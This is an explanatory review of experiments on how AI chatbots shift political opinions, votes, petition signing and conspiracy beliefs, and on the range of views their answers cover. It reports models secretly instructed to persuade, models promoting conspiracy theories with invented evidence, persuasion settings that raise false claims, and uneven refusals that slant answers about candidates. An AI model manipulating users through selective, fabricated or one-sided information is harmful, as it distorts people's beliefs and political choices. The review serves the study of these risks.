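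Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. The best-known result, that Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, sounds larger because it counts each person as a whole vote. Someone who moved from 50–50 to 55–45 became a Biden voter.

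All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, but the experiment can't show that this caused the shift, because no participants talked to a balanced model. Undecided voters who received more pro-Biden replies moved further towards him. Trump supporters showed no such pattern, and some said the chatbot's bias had put them off Biden.

Potter and colleagues also found that refusals can contribute to slant. When they asked 18 models about the negative effects of each candidate's policies, the models refused 36 percent of the questions about Biden and 17 percent of those about Trump. A voter who asked about both would have heard more criticism of Trump, even if every answer was accurate.

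*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 4,088 Americans. About three quarters of them discussed policies such as ranked-choice voting and tax reform with a chatbot, while the rest chatted with one about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with each other and question experts. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the policy conversations seem to have caused it. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects, so opinions may have moved because all six gave people similar information or because all six leaned the same way. The match with deliberative polls makes information the more likely explanation, though it doesn't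 rule out a shared lean.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran the most direct test, a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans. They measured the positions of 43 models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, then chose models from the conservative and liberal ends for each topic. Some participants talked to one of these models with a hidden instruction to argue its side. Others talked to one of the same models, instructed only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Comparison groups talked to a model that presented both sides or had no conversation. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported a specific proposal.

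The models told to argue moved people 10.6 percentage points further than the models that behaved naturally, which had no detectable effect. In the natural conversations, the odds of taking the conservative side were 0.98 times as high after talking to a conservative-leaning model as after talking to a liberal-leaning one (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). At the upper end of that range, if 50 percent of people took the conservative side after talking to a liberal-leaning model, 54 percent would do so after talking to a conservative-leaning one. The study's overall average shift of 3.5 points includes both kinds of conversation, but the shift comes from the models told to argue, so the average does not describe ordinary use.

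These conversations may have contained little built-in slant, so the null result does not show that people resist it. Of the natural conversations, 50 percent ended on the model's side, compared with 60 percent when the model was instructed to argue. The researchers had measured the models' political leanings by having them answer survey questions as an American voter, and those leanings may not come up in a three-minute chat about a proposal. Many people also have firm opinions on guns and immigration, while Fisher and colleagues chose topics that few participants knew much about.

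This result may conflict only slightly with Shu and colleagues'. For the liberal-leaning models that behaved naturally, the margin of error includes a liberal shift of roughly 0.1 SD, slightly smaller than the 0.14 SD they found for default summaries. Together, the two studies suggest that a single exposure to a model's built-in slant has at most a small average effect on opinions, at least for the models and topics they tested.

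Some current models may have more influence than that. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Grok 4.6 pulled its policy advice towards its own view, scoring 1.52 on that measure, while the other five models scored no more than 0.31. These scores describe the advice, not its effect on users, but they suggest that an experiment averaging over several chatbots could miss the influence of one.

### Whether people notice, and whether it lasts

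People often fail to notice a slant, even a strong one. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 10 percent of people whose assistant shared their opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant disagreed with them. Science News reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions in Williams-Ceci's experiments called them "reasonable and balanced". A slant seems easier to spot in conversation, since 54 percent of the people who talked to one of Fisher and colleagues' biased models recognised the bias. Neither Shu and colleagues nor Aldahoul and colleagues give comparable figures.

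Noticing an assistant's bias may not do much to prevent it from shifting people's opinions. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the opinions of people who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those of people who didn't, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, some participants received a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted any less.

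Warnings have worked better when a chatbot openly argues for a position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the other party. One possible reason is that people can argue back against a chatbot's arguments, whereas a writing suggestion mixes with their own thoughts as they write.

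None of these experiments checked later whether participants' opinions stayed changed. Williams-Ceci's team surveyed people weeks before the writing task but not weeks after it. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of campaign advertisements usually do. But someone may see an advertisement only once and use the same chatbot every day, so repeated use could keep renewing even a small shift.

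## How far can a chatbot move opinions when it argues for a side?

Most studies of chatbots and opinion use a chatbot that openly argues for one side of a set topic. In the largest of these experiments, a conversation of less than ten minutes shifted opinions by about 2 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, and part of the shift lasted for weeks. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, models moved opinions only when the researchers told them to argue.

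Few people ask a chatbot to change their mind, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of everyday effects. They are still relevant to ordinary answers because chatbots seem to persuade mainly through factual claims, which ordinary answers also contain.

### Three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans, about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

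Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger.

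A shift of 3.9 points on this scale does not mean that 3.9 percent of voters switched sides. Suppose that 0 means complete support for Harris and 100 complete support for Trump, and that 100 Trump voters talk to the chatbot. The same average shift of four points could arise in very different ways:

| What happens | Average shift | Votes that change |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people move from 90 to 86 | 4 points | 0 |
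| Four people move from 100 to 0 and the rest stay put | 4 points | 4 |
| All 100 people move from 52 to 48 | 4 points | 100 |

Researchers have to ask about votes separately. Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the opponent. The figures for Canada and Poland come from the main version of the chatbot, which was free to use facts.

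| Candidate the chatbot argued for | Extra share who would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (US) | 3.1 percentage points |
| Donald Trump (US) | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 |

No group had a neutral conversation, so each figure combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. Harris's support rose by 2.1 points among people whose chatbot argued for her, so roughly a third of her 3.1-point advantage came from the other group moving away from her. The figures also measure intentions stated right after the conversation, and some people would have changed their minds again before election day.

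The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they argued for more inclined to vote. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher afterwards, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Harris one rated theirs 2.4 points higher. The median participant was already certain to vote, so most people's ratings had little room to rise. In Canada and Poland the effects on turnout were less consistent, and only Trzaskowski's supporters showed a clear overall gain.

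### Policy questions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

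Across all the versions tested, people who talked to a persuasive model ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to its position than the control group. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. If opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, 9.4 points is between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, somewhat more than the quarter of a standard deviation that deliberately slanted summaries produced.

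A model's training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. Using ten times as much computation to train a model added only about 1.6 points. A routine update could therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive, whether or not the company intended it.

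Small models can also be made persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and always sent the reply it ranked highest. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's permission.

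*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven somewhat newer models with actual campaign advertisements in two experiments, held in August and November 2025 with 19,145 people in total. A chatbot arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. Chatbots arguing against a minimum wage increase shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video tested in an earlier study.

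These figures measure how many people changed sides, not how far average ratings moved, although some of those people may only have gone from undecided to slight agreement. The comparison with advertisements also doesn't adjust for length. The advertisements were videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

In the November experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but the models ranked in the same order on the minimum wage, where the estimates were more precise. Developers have since released stronger models, so this ranking may no longer hold.

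The models almost never declined to argue. Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in the November experiment in which Claude presented both sides instead of arguing for the one it was assigned. The Oversight Board had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many requests for flyers and limericks about political leaders, so a model that is cautious about one kind of political request may be willing to fulfil another.

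*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The conversations were typed, which suits a system that can produce hundreds of relevant words in seconds.

### How long the shifts last

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants from their first experiment a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. At that rate, an initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that about a third of the initial shift in the election experiments remained some weeks later.

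Changes in conspiracy beliefs have lasted longer. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. The reduction in belief was essentially unchanged two months later. One possible reason for the difference is that a voter keeps hearing both sides of an election campaign, while someone who has learned what is wrong with a moon-landing conspiracy theory may not hear a good defense of it.

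### From opinions to actions

Someone who agrees with a cause may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants talked to a chatbot about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

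Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations slightly. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity.

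The effects on attitudes in the second experiment were smaller, at 0.15 SD for support for the petition and 0.18 SD for support for the organisation. Chatbots that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are very imprecise because they compare so few versions of the chatbot. By the standard formula, the first is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare versions rather than people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

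In the first experiment, telling the model to use information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, the information strategy increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

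Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Similarly, in the American election experiment, preferences changed mostly among a candidate's opponents, while turnout rose mostly among supporters. A chatbot could therefore make a position more visible without winning it any new supporters, and that visibility could still move the Overton window.

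Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues note that these participants were paid to talk to the AI, and that signing a petition takes little effort. Getting people to talk to the AI at all may be harder than persuading them once they do.

### Why facts do most of the work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The others recommended techniques such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than the basic one.

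The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so 15 extra claims would be associated with about 4.5 points more. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so other differences between the conversations could explain some of this relationship.

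Tailoring the model's arguments to personal details about the user increased the effect by only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The most direct evidence on facts comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory. By changing one feature of the conversation at a time, the researchers could see which features it needed. The first experiment included 1,290 people:

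| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version, the one without facts, differed clearly from the standard one. In it, the model still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

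Even the 3.8 points may overstate the effect of persuasion without facts. The first experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic. The second, which used GPT-5.2, did have one, and belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about subjects such as cats and dogs. But the groups were too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points, so rapport or a neutral tone could still have some effect.

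When instructed to inform rather than persuade, the AI still presented one-sided facts and counterarguments against the theory. This was enough to change opinions, with no sign that removing the aim of persuasion weakened the effect. For most of these theories the evidence really is one-sided, so leaving out the other side did little harm. On rent control, where each side has real evidence, the same approach would leave out arguments that a tenant might need.

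Experiments that removed facts from political conversations gave similar but less consistent results. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for Poilievre raised his share of stated votes by 7.2 points during the conversation when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it couldn't. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. According to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's summary of those experiments, removing facts still made the Canadian and Polish chatbots much less persuasive overall.

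Chen and colleagues' results are a stronger challenge to the idea that more facts mean more persuasion. They used the same information instruction as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but it helped some models and hurt others. These are the effects in their November experiment, in percentage points:

| Model | Told only to persuade | Also told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
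| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The drop for GPT-5 is unlikely to be a fluke, because GPT-4.1's persuasive effect also fell with this instruction, from 17.1 to 12.7 points in the August experiment. Chen and colleagues found that opinions moved further in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. Its use of sources and numbers was not related to the size of the shift. These are correlations, so it is possible that the chatbot suggested a phone call because the person already seemed convinced.

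The findings are consistent if a persuasive conversation needs enough relevant facts but gains little from extra ones. Newer models may already use plenty of evidence without being told to, so asking for more may crowd out other useful material. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment, the short replies contained a third fewer claims than the long ones and did at least as well. Chen and colleagues suggest another possibility, that forbidding a model to use facts makes it worse at conversation in general.

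A single reply can have most of the effect of a full conversation. In the second conspiracy experiment, one message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79 percent of that effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a larger advantage for conversation, which was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, but the messages still shifted opinions by about 7 points. An ordinary chatbot answer is much more like one of these messages than like a nine-minute debate.

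### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the settings that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
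|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |

Similarly, instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent.

The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would raise the average effect to 15.9 points. The average conversation would then contain 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 percent, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. In their experiments, the average conversation had 5.6 claims and about one error.

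The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce a great many claims probably runs out of well-established facts and adds weaker ones. Rand similarly told Science News, for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

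Chatbots may also make more factual errors when they argue for one side than for the other. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary on these experiments, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Making people believe false things

If facts persuade people mainly because they sound relevant, they should also persuade people of false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

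The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The figures are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate, truthful arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

With the first two versions, the AI was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, though refutation produced more very large changes. When the AI refuted a theory, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it promoted one. Participants didn't see the misleading AI as more biased than the refuting one. They rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

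The instruction to stay accurate helped in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations the AI failed to argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64 percent as large as the standard version's. In those conversations, fewer than 6 percent of its checkable claims were clearly false. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points.

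Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to true statements that mislead. For example, an AI could emphasise that governments have run secret programmes before and leave out the evidence against the alleged one. A fact-checker who checked each statement would find few errors.

This is the best experimental evidence that omission can change beliefs, but the AI was instructed to convince people, and participants had chosen theories they were undecided about. No two versions differed only in whether they left out a particular fact, so the experiments can't separate the effect of omitting evidence from the effect of the evidence presented.

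Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they were told that the AI had misled them and its false claims were rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But ordinary users rarely get a correction straight away, and a selective answer may contain no false claim to rebut.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models with their usual safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Despite its instructions, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in 15.6 percent, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points.

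That result complicates the case against restrictions. De Cock worries about how a company's limits affect the ideas users can explore, but here the model that refused its instructions left people with more accurate beliefs. However, someone other than the user had secretly instructed the chatbot to mislead, which is different from a user asking for the best case for a theory in order to understand it.

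In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and fell with GPT-5.2. People may become more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory but still expect others to think less of them for saying so.

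### What happens when users expect bias

Warnings about bias have worked better against chatbots that openly argue than against a biased autocomplete assistant, where they failed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had GPT-4.1 try to talk people out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

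Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Complete reversals also became rarer. Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34 percent of those who saw no warning gave it up, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger warning.

People kept listening to the chatbot after the warning, and those who read the stronger version wrote more and argued more. Most of the persuasive effect remained, which suggests that knowing a chatbot is on the other side does little to protect people from specific arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the warning made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions in future. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore keep supporters away from accurate corrections as well as slanted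 ones.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning that didn't mention either party. They warned people that companies or others can prompt a model to persuade, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models usually argued against the participant's initial position.

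Orchinik and Rand's main estimate is that the warning cut the shift in opinion by 48 percent. Telling people which way the model would argue added no detectable protection. The researchers also found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI.

The 48 percent figure depends on how the results are averaged. Measured in points on a 100-point scale, the average shift was 8.4 without a warning, and the warning reduced it by 2.1, or about a quarter. The benefit may also vary by topic, since the model's effect without a warning differed a good deal between topics.

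Disclosing that a chatbot is meant to persuade may not be enough to weaken its effect. In the conspiracy experiment, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds revised their beliefs by 9.1 points, not clearly less than the 10.9 points in the standard version. Orchinik and Rand also warned people that the information might be selective, which could explain why the two studies' results differ. The subject matter could also explain it, because people who expect selective evidence can more easily think of counterarguments about housing policy than about the melting point of steel.

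## Do people who learn from chatbots come away knowing fewer sides of a question?

Most experiments on persuasion measure how far people's ratings move, so they can't show whether people come to know of more positions or fewer. In one small experiment that did count arguments, people who researched a debated topic with a chatbot named about as many new arguments as people who used a search engine. Other studies find that people learn facts from AI at least as well as from a search engine or Wikipedia. There is better evidence that AI help makes different people's writing more alike.

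### What a model is willing to argue

*POW* measures how wide a range of political positions a model will argue for on request. The researchers used the Political Compass Test, 62 statements that place people on a left-right economic scale and a liberal-authoritarian social scale. They had 27 models write a short essay on each statement, both without a role and in eight extreme roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged whether each essay agreed with the statement.

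Each role gives one point on the compass. The researchers drew an outline around each model's points and calculated the share of the compass inside it. A model that takes much the same positions in every role covers a small share.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.6% | GPT-5 mini, 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 29.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 67.5% |
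| Meta | Llama 2, 1.7% | Llama 4, 50.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1, 0.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B, 51.8% | Qwen 3, 21.4% |

The range of positions mostly grew, although Alibaba's shrank and DeepSeek-R1 covered only 1.3 percent of the compass. But many later models were further left and more socially liberal when they weren't assigned a role. On the economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), GPT-4o scored −0.4 and GPT-5 mini scored −6.2. Users may therefore get a wider range of positions than before if they ask for one, but a more one-sided answer if they just ask a question.

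Few models would argue for authoritarian positions, or for right-wing economics combined with liberal social views, which is roughly what many American libertarians believe. A small area doesn't prove that a model is unwilling, because a weak model may be bad at playing roles. The area also doesn't measure how good the arguments are. Few users ask a chatbot to play an extremist, so the area is closer to the widest range of views a determined user could get than to the range in ordinary answers.

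### Whether people find their own view in an answer

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary answers. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest on subjects such as parenting, work and religion. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote down their own view, read answers from eight models, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented that view. They also voted on whether they agreed with statements other participants had written.

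The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a group's view as represented if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score on a question is then:

score = viewpoints represented / viewpoints found

For example, the researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. They also calculated a weighted score, which is the share of participants whose views the answer represented. If 61 percent of participants held one of those two views and 5 percent held the other, the weighted score would be 0.66.

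The models' average scores across all questions ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3). Combining the best of all eight answers to each question would raise the score to only 0.69. Weighted scores averaged 0.48, so for a typical answer, about half of participants were in groups that didn't feel well represented.

These scores make the answers look narrower than they are, because very few people held some of the viewpoints. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the researchers sorted them by viewpoint into 17 groups on defunding the police and 13 on gay conversion therapy. On conversion therapy, three of the models represented two of the 13 groups and so scored 0.15. But those two groups contained 82 percent of the participants, so the 11 missing groups had about one person each.

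The weighted score avoids this problem, and on some questions the models do even worse on it. On universal basic income, the groups that any one model represented made up at most about 8 percent of participants. The answers may still have mentioned the other views. Someone might give a 3 to an answer that describes their view briefly or unsympathetically, but a reader who had never heard of that view would still learn that it exists. The study measures how well people feel an answer represents them, which is only a rough guide to what a newcomer would learn from it.

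*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that chatbot answers also cover fewer views when the user reveals an opinion. It breaks people's contributions to public discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer includes. Users often reveal what they think before they ask a question, so tests with neutral questions may overstate the range of views users get in practice.

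### Newer models and training for breadth

Newer models don't clearly do better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three of them on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how their participants would have rated the answers. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the original eight models on these questions, scored 0.362. When the researchers compared such predictions with real ratings, the scores differed by up to 0.10, so only Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly lower than o4-mini.

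An earlier Gemini model had the largest area in *POW*. The model versions and the tests differ, but a model can argue for almost any position on request and still offer only a few unprompted.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to include more perspectives in their answers without being asked to. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a program compared the perspectives in each answer with a reference list. Answers that matched more perspectives on the list earned a larger reward. Answers also earned a second, smaller reward for keeping their perspectives distinct. Without that second reward, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer answers.

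On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 after being trained for breadth. The untrained version scored 0.337, even when instructed to give many perspectives. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B, at 0.441, with the same instruction.

An AI judge produced all these scores, and nobody tested whether readers of the trained model's answers learned about more positions. The reference lists also came mostly from an AI, though people reviewed them. The model may therefore have learned to cover the views that another model tends to list.

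### The cost of presenting every side

A person's cognitive map includes which positions exist and how much support each has. An answer that gives every position equal space can misrepresent that support, a familiar problem in journalism called false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that about half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although most climate scientists already agreed that humans were contributing. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of a question. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, people thought the experts agreed less, even though they had seen the numbers.

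The usual standard for including a view in an answer can admit false beliefs. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. By the second test, a false belief qualifies once enough people hold it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should measure coverage together with validity and check who decided which views were defensible.

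Suppose a tenth of a country believes that vaccines cause autism, and a parent asks a chatbot whether they do. If the chatbot describes the belief and then explains that large studies have found no link, the parent would learn that the position exists and that the evidence is against it. But people who hold the belief would probably say the answer doesn't represent them, so it would score lower on coverage. Presenting the belief as one reasonable perspective among several could raise the score, but it would mislead the parent. Weighting views by popularity doesn't solve the problem, because some false beliefs are popular.

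Adding more views also has drawbacks, even when no view is false. Stray and colleagues point out that including one group's view can make another group approve of the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read. An answer that gave all 17 views on defunding the police would score perfectly for coverage, but many readers would probably stop before the end.

### Counting the arguments people learn

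In *Search or Chat?* (2026), Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues tested whether people learn fewer arguments from a chatbot than from a search engine. They gave each of 194 people one of four statements, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Students should have to wear school uniforms". Participants listed as many arguments for and against their statement as they could, then researched the topic with either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. Afterwards they listed arguments again and explained their own position.

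| Outcome | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Critical reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Time spent on research | 479 seconds | 329 seconds |

The researchers predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both arguments and reasoning, but found no significant difference on either. The standard errors they report imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in new arguments from about 0.4 fewer for chatbot users to about 0.8 more. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large loss, but not against a small one.

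Several features of the experiment could have hidden a difference. Most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms, so there was little left to learn. No group listed arguments twice without doing any research, so some of the "new" arguments may be ones people already knew but only thought of the second time. Chatbot users also spent nearly 50 percent longer on the task, and might have learned less in the same time. The participants were highly educated, and 68 percent lived in South Africa, so the result may not apply to other populations.

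Larger experiments on other subjects did find a disadvantage. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun with 10,462 people in total. Participants developed shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad reports that participants who had used AI then wrote shorter, more generic advice for others, with fewer facts. The proposed reason is that people who search have to find and combine the sources themselves.

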